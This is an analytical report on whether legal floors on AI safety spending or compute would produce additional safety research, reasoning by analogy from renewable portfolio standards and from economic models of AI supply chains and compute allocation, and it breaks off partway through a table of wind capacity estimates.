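# Whether binding compute, energy and spending rules would redirect investment toward AI safety work

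## The question, the proposals and the terms

Governments often require firms to buy, build or fund more of something than they otherwise would. Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. India requires its larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profits on social causes. Such a rule, with a stated amount and a penalty for falling short, is called a mandate. Researchers, policy groups and at least one state legislator have proposed similar rules that would make companies developing advanced AI put a minimum share of their money or computing power into making their systems safe.

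Whether that would work depends on a question economists have studied mostly in energy: does requiring an activity by law produce more of it than the market would have produced anyway? Wind and solar power grew a great deal after American states began to require them. Over the same years, turbines and panels became much cheaper, and companies with no legal duty to do so began signing power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a generator's electricity. Some of the growth would therefore have come without the mandates. The same question applies to AI developers, since the large ones already pay people to do safety research. A law might lead them to do more of it, or it might only require what they already do.

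### Four kinds of rule

A quota on output requires a firm to deliver a stated quantity of something. The usual example is a state renewable portfolio standard (RPS), a rule on renewable electricity that regulators enforce by counting megawatt-hours. A spending floor, such as India's 2% rule, requires a firm to devote at least a stated share of its money or compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models) to a named purpose. The regulator measures the money or compute committed, so a company can comply in full by supporting a bad project.

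A limit on an input restricts the resources firms can use, such as electricity or advanced chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one such limit, a ban on new AI data centres. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that such a ban would slow AI research and rule out using new AI resources on other problems.

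A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set one at 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers who exceed it would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would face daily fines if they refused.

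Only the quota and the spending floor specify both the activity lawmakers want to increase and an amount. Under a limit on chips, a developer that has to cut something could cut safety experiments before capability research, the work meant to make models more powerful. The testing duty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill creates some work, and a developer that feared failing the tests might spend more on safety to pass. But that spending would be a side effect, and a developer confident of passing could leave its research budget unchanged.

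### How a renewable portfolio standard works

The legislature sets a target as a share of each supplier's retail sales and usually raises it over time, say from 20% one year to 22% the next. (The figures here and in the next two paragraphs are invented.) A supplier that sells 1 million megawatt-hours in the first year owes 200,000 megawatt-hours of renewable power. Nobody can trace electricity from a particular wind farm to a particular customer, so regulators use renewable energy certificates (RECs). An eligible plant earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and its owner can sell the certificate with the power or separately. At the end of the year the supplier hands in 200,000 certificates, and the regulator retires them so no one can use them again.

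Because certificates can be traded, the supplier can buy them instead of building plants itself. Income from certificates encourages others to build new plants. Suppose a wind farm needs $45 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs, but its power sells for only $35. A $12 certificate for each megawatt-hour raises its revenue to $47, which makes the farm worth building.

A supplier that falls short typically pays a fixed sum for each missing certificate. At $50 each, a shortfall of 10,000 certificates costs $500,000. The payment also caps the certificate price, since no supplier will pay $60 to avoid a $50 charge. If a state sets the payment too low, suppliers pay it instead of buying certificates, and the wind farms aren't built. The law can also fail if plants that investors would have built anyway already earn more certificates than the target requires. The price then drops towards zero, certificates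 add almost nothing to anyone's income, and the law redirects no investment even though every supplier complies.

States also differ on which sources count, whether old plants qualify and whether a supplier can use certificates from a neighbouring state. The same 20% can therefore require a lot of new construction or very little.

### Binding, additional, relabelled, displaced

Economists call a requirement binding when it exceeds what firms would have done without it. Investment or jobs are additional if they would not have existed without the rule. Relabelling and displacement commonly make the increase that firms report differ from the additional increase. Relabelling means reporting existing activity under the name that the rule rewards. Displacement means that a rise in the targeted activity comes with a fall in another firm, place or budget.

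An imaginary AI developer plans to spend $10 billion on research next year and, without any rule, would put $400 million of that into safety. A floor of 3% would require $300 million and change nothing. A floor of 10% would bind, because the company would have to report $1 billion. If it finds $350 million by counting its existing office security and routine product testing as safety, that part is relabelling. The other $250 million is new money in its safety budget. But if $100 million of that pays for researchers hired away from universities and nonprofits that cannot replace them, that part of the work has moved, not grown. Reported safety spending rises by $600 million, of which $150 million, a quarter, is additional.

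Even the $150 million needs a further check to see how much of it pays for safety-relevant AI work, meaning research and engineering intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it could instead pay lawyers to write reports that prove compliance.

### What people have proposed for AI

In October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Insurance Journal reported. Bengio said the matter was urgent because AI was advancing much faster than the precautions.

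The call specified one third but left most other terms open. It covered both public and private money. It also grouped safety with ethical use, so a company could presumably have met it with work on fairness or privacy and none on catastrophic risk. In Insurance Journal's account, the one third was something that companies and governments "should" do, while the proposed government mandate was for legal liability for harms that companies could have foreseen and prevented.

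*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a much more detailed floor. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. Among several options, it suggests that each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. Companies could instead donate the safety research compute to outside safety nonprofits. Outside auditors with wide access inside the company would check the shares.

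That leaves 5% for capability research, so safety would take five sixths of all the compute that does not serve customers. The 2023 figure of one third is much smaller, though it is a share of money rather than compute. Together, the 70% and 25% minimums tightly cap capability research. The proposal is therefore both a spending floor and an input limit, and its main purpose is to slow that research.

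The group's plan for enforcing the 25% is the part most relevant to a safety mandate. A regulator would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so auditors would mainly check that the company had published its results and code, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

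The group acknowledges that this has a drawback. A company that does not want to expose its production code may run its safety experiments on something else, and the results may then be less relevant to the systems people use. The group would therefore set the minimum at about 5% at first, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress.

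AI Futures Project also ran these shares through its forecasting model, starting from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. It assumed that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, doubling the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. The projections cover how fast capabilities would advance but don't estimate how much good safety research a company would get from its 25%.

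The group's best guess at the ideal is a ceiling on risk rather than compute shares, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's operations are. But it concedes that such a ceiling would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low and might do too little for long-run safety research. This is among the clearest arguments for a floor in this debate, because it suggests that lawmakers who want more of a particular kind of research may not get it from a rule aimed at something else.

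Under the Institute for Progress plan set out by Fist and colleagues, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research (research that AI systems themselves carry out) are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Incentives to move compute and staff out of the risky activity would take effect only after a company crossed a threshold. Those resources could go to research that makes further automation safer, including work to make society more resilient, or to spreading existing AI capabilities by serving customers and building new applications.

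The scheme is attractive because little is lost if the risks never arrive. But it sets no minimum share for safety work, and since moving resources into customer products also counts, a company could apparently comply by moving everything there. Fist and colleagues leave open whether the government should try to influence where the resources go. They want companies to publish how they divide their compute among tasks but advise against legally requiring it, and a regulator could hardly enforce a minimum share without those figures. They also suggest a more direct approach, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would contract with developers and could subsidise compute for their safety teams, so taxpayers would fund the extra research.

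### Whether any bill contains a spending floor

State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major AI developers in California to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and submit to independent verification, according to a short radio report, KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The report, from late October, mentions no penalty and doesn't give the percentage, so nobody can judge from it whether developers would have to do more safety research than they already do. It also doesn't specify whether "research" means money, staff or compute. It is unclear whether Becker had formally introduced the bill, because the headline says he will and the text says he has.

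California's governor, Gavin Newsom, followed in November with recommendations for AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to the summary in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The summary does not list a spending share.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes proposals in Congress for audits, shutdown mechanisms, standards for AI agents and an outright ban on superintelligence. None of the bills it describes requires companies to devote a set share of their resources to safety. Some federal proposals do use research spending to help determine which companies must test, report and accept outside review. Congressman Franklin, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, praises the bipartisan FRONTIER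 Act for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft builds on a framework covering developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under both proposals, companies would still decide how much of their research budget goes to safety, as they do under the state safety laws already in force.

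President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord in September 2026, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in 2027, but Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where they will have 56. He looks to California for a stopgap. If a safety floor becomes law in the United States soon, it seems more likely to be a state law than a federal one.

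### What the evidence can show

As of December 2026, no known law required a fixed share of AI spending or compute to go to safety. The case for such a law therefore has to rely on analogies with other industries, modeling, and early observations of how AI developers behave.

An economic model uses assumptions about what firms want and what things cost to predict what firms would do under a given rule. It can help identify when a floor would increase safety work and when it would mostly increase relabelling. It is less useful for estimating how large either effect would be in practice.

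Causal studies of renewable mandates often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not. If capacity grew by 300 megawatts in the average state with a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) and by 200 in similar states without one, the estimated effect of the RPS is 100 megawatts. This estimate is right only if capacity would have grown equally in both groups without the RPS. It is also wrong when suppliers under an RPS buy certificates from wind farms in the comparison states, because the RPS then causes construction there too.

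Construction records are simpler to use. They show what was built and who bought the power, which gives a rough upper limit on the direct effect of mandates, since investors would have built some of those plants anyway. Studies of employment and patents are closer to the purpose of a safety floor, which is to get more people doing research and to change what they research. However, a count of jobs in one industry can miss the workers who left another. Laws that fix a share of spending, like India's, are legally the most similar to a safety floor, and company accounts from before and after such a law can show whether companies relabelled existing spending.

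All of this applies to AI only by analogy, and that may remain true for a long time. A federal floor would cover the few leading American developers at once, leaving no similar companies outside the rule to compare them with.

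## What economic models predict about required spending

A hypothetical AI developer that spends $400 million of its $10 billion research budget (4%) on safety would have to report another $600 million under a 10% floor. If a quarter of that increase is relabelled existing work, real safety spending rises by $450 million.

The real increase in safety spending equals the budget, times the gap between the floor and the share the company would have chosen without the law, times the fraction of the reported rise that is not relabelling. Regulators set the floor and can find out the budget, but once the law applies, nobody can observe the share the company would have chosen without it. Suppose this developer would have reached 8% on its own within three years because its customers wanted safer products. In the third year, the 10% floor would then add only $200 million, or $150 million after relabelling.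 A regulator who measured from the old 4% would credit the law with three times as much.

The assumption that relabelling always accounts for a quarter of the reported rise is also a simplification. Relabelling costs almost nothing, so a company would presumably relabel all the work it could before spending new money. Suppose the developer has $500 million of security and testing work that an auditor would accept as safety. A 9% floor then produces no new work, a 10% floor produces $100 million and a 15% floor produces $600 million. Low floors are nearly useless in this version and high ones do fairly well, whereas with a fixed quarter, new work makes up three quarters of the reported rise under every binding floor. Company accounts could show which version is closer to the truth.

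In both versions, the research budget stays at $10 billion, but a company can also meet a percentage requirement by cutting its other research spending. If the developer cut its total budget to $9 billion, it would have to spend $900 million on safety instead of $1 billion. Economists have studied this problem closely in renewable electricity, where the legal target is also a ratio, though their models apply to a safety spending floor only by analogy.

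### Why a binding quota can disappoint

A state can meet a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) by building more wind farms or by using less electricity. *What Determines Effectiveness of Renewable Energy Standards?* (Fullerton and Ta, 2022) models a state economy in which electricity use can fall so much that renewable output falls too.

They assume that renewable power costs more than fossil power. They also assume that wind and solar become costlier as the state requires more of them, because the grid then needs more backup plants, batteries and long power lines. A higher standard therefore raises the price of electricity. Households become slightly poorer and buy less of everything, and producers replace some electricity with other inputs. Both responses reduce total electricity use while the standard raises the renewable share of it. In percentage changes,

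$$\hat R = \hat\eta - (\gamma_E + \gamma_X\sigma_X)\,\hat P_E$$

where $\hat R$ is the change in renewable output, $\hat\eta$ the change in the required share and $\hat P_E$ the change in the electricity price. The terms $\gamma_E$ and $\gamma_X$ are the fractions of the economy's resources that go into electricity and into everything else, and $\sigma_X$ measures how easily producers can do without electricity. Renewable output falls when the second term is larger than the first.

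Suppose, using invented figures, that fossil power costs $40 per megawatt-hour, renewable power costs $50, and the required renewable share rises from 20% to 22%. The average cost rises about 0.5%, from $42.00 to $42.20. Renewable output falls only if total electricity use drops by more than 9%. If a 1% higher price cuts use by about 1%, the average price has to rise by 10%, to $46.20. The two extra percentage points would then have to push the cost of all renewable power from $50 to about $68. Renewable output could therefore fall, but only with very steep integration costs or buyers who cut their use sharply when prices rise.

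Fullerton and Ta also looked at state data from 1990 to 2015. After states adopted an RPS, emissions fell and electricity prices eventually rose, but renewable generation did not change significantly. This is consistent with their model but supports it only weakly because, as they acknowledge, a standard that did not bind would give the same result. They do not claim that their tests prove causation. In the journal version, *What Determines Effectiveness of Renewable Energy Standards?* (2025), the data best support two narrower predictions. Among states with stricter standards, those with more potential for hydro, geothermal and biomass power, which operators can switch on when needed, tended to have lower electricity prices, and those with more erratic wind tended to use less fossil fuel.

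Bento, Garg and Kaffine (2018), in *Emissions reductions or green booms?*, start from the same ratio, but in their model renewable output always rises. The standard mainly expands renewables in some cases and mainly shrinks fossil power in others. They show that an RPS acts as both a tax on fossil power and a subsidy to renewable power. If the requirement has a value of μ per megawatt-hour and the required share is s, fossil plants lose μ × s per megawatt-hour and renewable plants gain μ × (1 − s). With a hypothetical μ of $20 and a 10% standard, fossil plants lose $2 and renewable plants gain $18. At 50%, fossil plants lose $10 and renewable plants gain $10.

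A standard therefore acts almost entirely as a subsidy when it is low, and increasingly as a tax as it rises. Its effect also depends on how easily renewable supply can expand. Arizona had a 6% standard and good sites, so tightening its standard would mostly produce a renewables boom. New York, with a 29% standard and poorer sites, would get a smaller boom and larger emission cuts. Bento and colleagues simulated 27 states and the District of Columbia, and none got both a large boom and large emission cuts.

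They also simulated a typical state that moves from 10% to 30% renewable electricity. Renewable output rises by 120%, the income of people who own renewable sites rises by nearly 200%, fossil output falls by 25%, and the electricity price rises by only about 1.25%. These totals come from adding percentage changes over many small steps, which understates the growth in renewables. If the renewable share triples and total electricity use falls by about 1.25%, renewable output has to nearly triple.

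The two models disagree mainly about prices, which can be measured. A University of Chicago working paper, *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost Effective Carbon Abatement?*, finds that electricity prices are 11% higher seven years after a state passes such a standard. Bento and colleagues predict a much smaller increase, probably in part because their model omits the cost of handling intermittent power. But an 11% increase is still too small to make a fall in renewable output likely. If demand responds one for one, it cuts electricity use by about 10%, so renewable output falls only if the required share grows by less than about a tenth over the same seven years, such as from 10% to 11%. According to Bento and colleagues, the average standard rose from about 10% to 15% between 2012 and 2016.

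Introducing a floor on safety spending is even less likely to reduce that spending. To meet a 10% floor while spending less than its original $400 million on safety, the hypothetical developer would have to cut its research budget by more than 60%. Safety spending is much more likely to rise, but by less than lawmakers intended.

The tax-and-subsidy result applies more directly to AI safety. A low safety floor would mostly expand safety research, and a high one would increasingly hold back everything else. The AI Futures Project's proposed shares, which leave 5% of compute for capability research, amount to a very high floor. In the electricity model, the gains from the boom also go largely to landowners with windy or sunny sites, whose income rises faster than output. The scarce resource in AI safety is presumably experienced researchers. If their number grows slowly, part of the required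 spending will raise their pay without adding research.

Bento and colleagues also found two forms of displacement. When Colorado raises its standard in their simulation, capital moves there from Kansas, which then generates less renewable power. A separate quota for solar raises solar output but reduces wind. By analogy, a spending floor in California could draw safety researchers from other places, and a floor that recognised only one kind of safety research could shrink the others. Job moves and publications would make both effects fairly easy to check.

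### When one company builds on another's model

AI companies have reasons of their own to make their products safe, since accidents cost them money, whereas electricity suppliers in these models have no such reason to prefer renewable power. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much safety AI companies' own incentives produce when one company supplies a language model and several competing companies build products on it. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

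The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do for its own version.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each extra round helps less than the one before. Without a rule, each agency therefore has a target level of safety and trains up to it, counting whatever the provider has already done. The target is

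$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where b is how much accidents cost, A is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of safety training and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. With β equal to 1, accidents have to become four times as costly to double the target.

The provider tends to do too little safety work. This work helps all the agencies at once, so the total benefit can be large, but the provider recovers its spending only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what each agency gains. The agencies together would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already decided how much to spend. The agencies themselves generally do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what each gains from a safer product comes from taking customers from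 the others.

Tsoy then adds two kinds of rule. One, a downstream rule, sets a minimum level of safety for the finished product. Suppose, using invented units, that each agency's target is 100 units of safety, of which the provider supplies 30 and the agency adds 70. By Tsoy's Proposition 6.1, a minimum of 80 changes nothing, since the product is already at 100. A minimum of 130 binds, and in this example the provider stays at 30 while each agency adds 100. In other cases the provider also supplies more, but it never supplies less.

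An upstream rule sets a minimum for the provider's own work, so it is the closer analogue of a spending floor on AI developers. In Proposition 6.2, the provider raises its work to the minimum while the agencies keep following the same top-up rule. If the minimum is 50, each agency cuts its contribution from 70 to 50 and the product's safety stays at 100. The rule binds and the provider spends more, but this only saves the agencies money. Only a minimum above 100 makes the product safer.

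When a provider makes its model safer, the businesses that use it may spend less on their own filters and testing. An audit of the provider alone would miss this displacement along the supply chain, but researchers could test for it by checking whether those businesses cut such spending after the release of a noticeably safer model.

A very high downstream minimum may lead the agencies to stop using the language model because it no longer saves them money. A very high upstream minimum may push the provider's costs above its fees, and the provider may leave the market.

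In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise the safety target without any spending rule, though they reduce profits. Subsidies raise it without reducing profits but need public money. Their effect depends on who receives them. While the agencies are still adding to the provider's safety effort, subsidizing the agencies makes the product safer, but a small subsidy to the provider mostly saves the agencies effort.

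The model leaves out catastrophic risk, which is a serious gap here. In the model, the agencies care about safety because they pay for accidents. But a company would bear only a small part of the losses from a disaster that harmed millions of people, so it could aim to do far too little to prevent one. The agencies would then have little voluntary safety work to withdraw, and an upstream minimum might add more than the example suggests. Tsoy's conclusions apply better to rude or misleading chatbots than to the dangers that most supporters of a safety floor have in mind.

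He also assumes that enforcement is perfect, that there is only one provider, that downstream firms are identical, and that more safety training never makes the language model less useful. Because he assumes perfect enforcement, his analysis does not account for relabelling.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that creates a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety and performance, and specialists who then adapt it to particular uses. The two sides bargain in advance over how to split the revenue. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no rules at all, across a wide range of settings. One plausible reason is that the creator does less safety work, knowing that the law obliges the specialists to make up a shortfall.

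Tsoy finds no such effect, and he attributes the difference to the other model treating costs more simply and not directly modelling downstream competition and bargaining. Both results call for caution because the direction of the effect depends on modelling choices that nobody has checked against real companies. Researchers could settle the disagreement by tracking what model developers spend on safety after a government regulates only the users of their models, such as hospitals or banks. Proposed safety floors would apply to the developers themselves, so they would avoid the arrangement in which Laufer and colleagues find that rules backfire.

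### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

At any given moment a developer has a fixed stock of chips, so any extra safety research required by a compute floor must take chips from other uses. This tradeoff is less obvious with a spending floor. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether those chips should come from customers or from capability research.

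Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control over AI. A regulator chooses the split that minimises that chance, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no stage of AI progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

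Shifting compute to safety work slows AI progress if the compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to each level of danger along the way. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of longer exposure, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

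But slowing research also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. The harm from that second delay depends on how many of those chips customers can then use. If they can use all of them, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so delay does a lot of harm and the regulator should take compute from customers now. If they can use none of them, their share stays at 45%, delay does little harm, and the regulator should take compute from capability research as well.

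Taking extra safety compute from customers is cheaper than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5% of the compute afterwards, and more expensive if they could use less.

If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' services and the shares are held constant, the limit on lost services allows safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The probability falls further, to 51%, if the company does most of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of all its compute and returning to 5% by the halfway point in AI capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger. Customers also lose less when the company takes compute from them early, since the models are weaker and there is less compute to give up.

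These percentages follow from an assumed scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, another figure from that example. This builds into the model the assumption that safety research works well. If the starting risk is 25%, and the benefit of a pause is scaled to match, the best early-weighted plan lowers the risk to 14%. In both cases the accumulated hazard falls by just under half, which suggests that the assumed productivity affects the result much more than the starting probability does.

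Half of safety learning in the economic model needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from studying AI models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

The answer to who should pay is quite sensitive to assumptions. The table gives Gan's break-even point when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Break-even share | Cheaper source of safety compute |
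|---|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use afterwards |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Extra services lose value quickly (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% | Capability research |
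| Extra services lose value slowly (power of three quarters) | 42.9% | Customers |

A break-even point above 100% means that capability research should contribute no matter what share of the freed chips customers can use, since that share can't exceed 100%. When the limit on lost services rises above about 30%, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use all the freed chips, because they have already lost so much service that each further loss hurts them more.

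Two of these assumptions can be compared with data, and both comparisons favour taking compute from capability research. The first is the share of compute that research already uses. The answer flips at about 64%, and one developer's accounts for 2026 suggest a higher share, although that figure also includes free users and internal use. The second is how quickly extra services lose value to customers. Gan's square root implies that a 1% price cut raises demand by about 2%. The short-run estimates he cites put the increase just above 1%, which implies that the value falls much faster and moves the break-even point far above 100%. Demand may respond more over longer periods, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the main case seems more favourable to capability research than the available data are.

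The advice to do safety work early conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a low floor and raise it, though the two could be compatible if the floor reached its full level before takeoff began. Otherwise, they differ because they make different assumptions about enforcement. The AI Futures Project starts low because companies might spend the safety share on capabilities. Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the split, and that the company has no aims of its own.

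His model leaves out relabelling. If relabelling made up a quarter of the increase from 5% to 14.8%, the real safety share would reach about 12.3%. The extra learning would fall by about a fifth rather than a quarter, because the last units of compute add the least learning.

A regulator's ignorance of how safety research works can raise risk more when that research may also make AI more capable. Gan considers a regulator who must set constant shares before knowing how safety research works. In ten versions of the technology where safety work does not advance capability, this ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best choice from the same menu of shares. When safety work may also advance capability, the increase reaches 5.9 points in the worst case, under the main limit on lost services and with customers able to use all the freed compute.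 So a regulator preparing a compute floor would learn more from measuring how much safety work advances capability than from checking whether safety research is weak. Developers could measure this directly by testing how much a given safety technique speeds up the training of more capable models.

Nobody can test the relation between safety knowledge and the probability of losing control, because that would require comparing many takeoffs. A lawmaker could use Gan's model to see which facts matter for a compute floor, but shouldn't quote 51% as the risk that would remain under such a floor.

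### How much to spend, and whether to tax chips instead

None of these models determines how large a floor should be. Tsoy calculates the safety levels that would maximise the industry's profit and the wellbeing of buyers and sellers, but his main measure excludes harm to consumers from accidents. Gan's 11.5% limit is a setting he chose. In a 2025 paper, the growth economist Charles Jones directly examined how much to spend to reduce the risk from AI.

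The general economic principle is to keep spending until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and another $1 billion of safety research would lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is also $1 billion, so spending should stop about there. If the same research lowered the probability by 0.1 points, the expected benefit would be ten times the cost. Estimates of the cost of a catastrophe and of how much research lowers its probability vary enormously, and a legislature that set a spending requirement of 10% or 33% would implicitly be taking a position on both.

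The time horizon also matters. In a 2016 model, Jones divided research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. When people get steadily less from extra consumption as they grow richer, the model shifts research towards saving lives, which would favour a spending floor that rises over time. Gan's advice to start with a high floor and lower it applies to a short period of danger. He notes that the results differ because his model values services equally at every date and assumes that the danger ends.

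According to Gan, Jones asks on the last page of the 2025 paper whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. The electricity and supply-chain models help show how such a tax would differ from a spending floor. A 1% tax on $60 billion of chip purchases would raise $600 million, the same as the imaginary developer's reported increase in safety spending under a 10% floor. The developer would owe the tax however it used the chips, so it would gain nothing by labeling capability research as safety research. Applicants for the money would be tempted to do so instead, but the government could reject weak proposals.

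The tax would also make chips more expensive for safety teams, and researchers outside the company might lack access to its most advanced models. Tsoy suggests one remedy, which is for a government to subsidise the company's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the industry. The money would then go to the company that has the models, but the government would again have to check how the company spent it.

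Public money can also displace private money. If developers cut their own safety budgets by $200 million once a $600 million public programme began, the net gain would be $400 million. In Tsoy's model, agencies likewise do less when their provider does more. Governments that already fund AI safety research could check for this now by comparing developers' safety budgets before and after a large round of grants in the same field.

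## Causal studies of renewable mandates and new capacity

In economic models, a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) usually expands renewable power, but the models can't establish how much any actual RPS has done so. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing American states, and their estimates range from a large effect on wind power to no detectable effect on renewables.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

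States choose whether to adopt a renewable portfolio standard (RPS), and those that do differ from the rest. *Causal Effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on Renewable Investments and Generation* (Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald, 2023) compares 30 states that adopted an RPS with 19 that did not, counting the District of Columbia as a state. In 1990 the future adopters had economic output of about $42,300 per person and the others about $34,100, in 2019 dollars. House members from the adopting states scored an average of 62 out of 100 for their environmental votes, against 42 elsewhere. Wind speeds barely differed. A rich state with environmentally minded voters might have built wind farms without a mandate, perhaps because it also offered tax breaks for building them.

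Wind farms in every state could also claim a federal production tax credit. Comparing states with and without an RPS removes the credit's effect if it helps both groups equally, but some farms may need both policies to be profitable. Suppose a planned wind farm would lose $10 per megawatt-hour without either policy, and the credit is worth $6 and a renewable energy certificate $5. Investors build the farm only if the state has an RPS, so the comparison attributes the whole farm to the RPS, although it needed the tax credit too. The estimates therefore describe what an RPS adds on top of a federal subsidy, which a safety floor for AI might not have.

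Certificate trading further complicates the comparison, because suppliers in a state with an RPS may pay for a wind farm in a state without one. The timing of the laws causes a subtler problem that may have distorted many older estimates.

### Why staggered adoption can mislead

States adopted their renewable portfolio standards (RPS) at different times, from Iowa in 1991 to Vermont in 2015. Most earlier studies used a form of difference-in-differences called two-way fixed effects, which removes each state's permanent characteristics and each year's nationwide changes, then attributes the remaining difference to the RPS. When states adopt at different times, this method partly compares later adopters with states that already have an RPS.

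Suppose two states would each build no wind farms without an RPS and 100 megawatts a year with one. The first state adopts an RPS in 2000 and the second in 2005, so each adds 500 megawatts between 2005 and 2010. If we compare their growth over those years, the second state's RPS appears to have had no effect, even though it caused all 500 megawatts of that state's growth. If construction in the first state had been speeding up, the second state's RPS would appear to have reduced construction. The older method averages comparisons like this one with sound ones.

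Deschenes and colleagues instead used a method that the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021, in which only states that have not yet adopted serve as comparisons. For states that adopted in year g, the effect in a later year t is

$$\text{Effect}_{g,t} = E\left[\,Y_t - Y_{g-1} - m_t(X)\,\right]$$

where $Y_t$ is a state's wind capacity in year t and $Y_{g-1}$ its capacity in the year before adoption. The term $m_t(X)$ is the change that the method would expect over the same period in a state with characteristics X, judging by states without an RPS. These characteristics include wind speed, sunshine, power lines, income, electricity prices and environmental voting. The researchers then averaged the effects across adoption years.

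### A large effect on wind and an unclear one on solar

Using data for 1990 to 2019, Deschenes and colleagues estimate that a renewable portfolio standard (RPS) increased wind capacity in adopting states by an average of 1,220 megawatts over the years since adoption. For states with at least 11 years of data before and after adoption, the average effect over the first 11 years was 713 megawatts. They summarise the range as 600 to 1,200 megawatts.

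They also call this a 44% increase, but the larger estimate, 1,220 megawatts, is 44% of the roughly 2,800 megawatts of wind capacity that the average adopting state had in 2019. If 1,220 of those megawatts came from the RPS, the state would have had about 1,550 without it, and the increase would be nearly 80%. Both percentages are rough because 1,220 is an average over many years and 2,800 is the total in one year.

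The estimate depends heavily on how one makes the comparison. Each row below gives the average effect over the first 11 years.

| Version of the estimate | Extra wind capacity per state | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Older method (two-way fixed effects) | 91 MW | Yes |
| Newer method, no adjustment for state characteristics | 394 MW | No |
| Adjusted for wind, sunshine and power lines | 306 MW | No |
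| Also adjusted for income, electricity prices and voting (preferred version) | 713 MW | Yes |
| Preferred version, without states whose standard required nothing new in some years | 681 MW | No |

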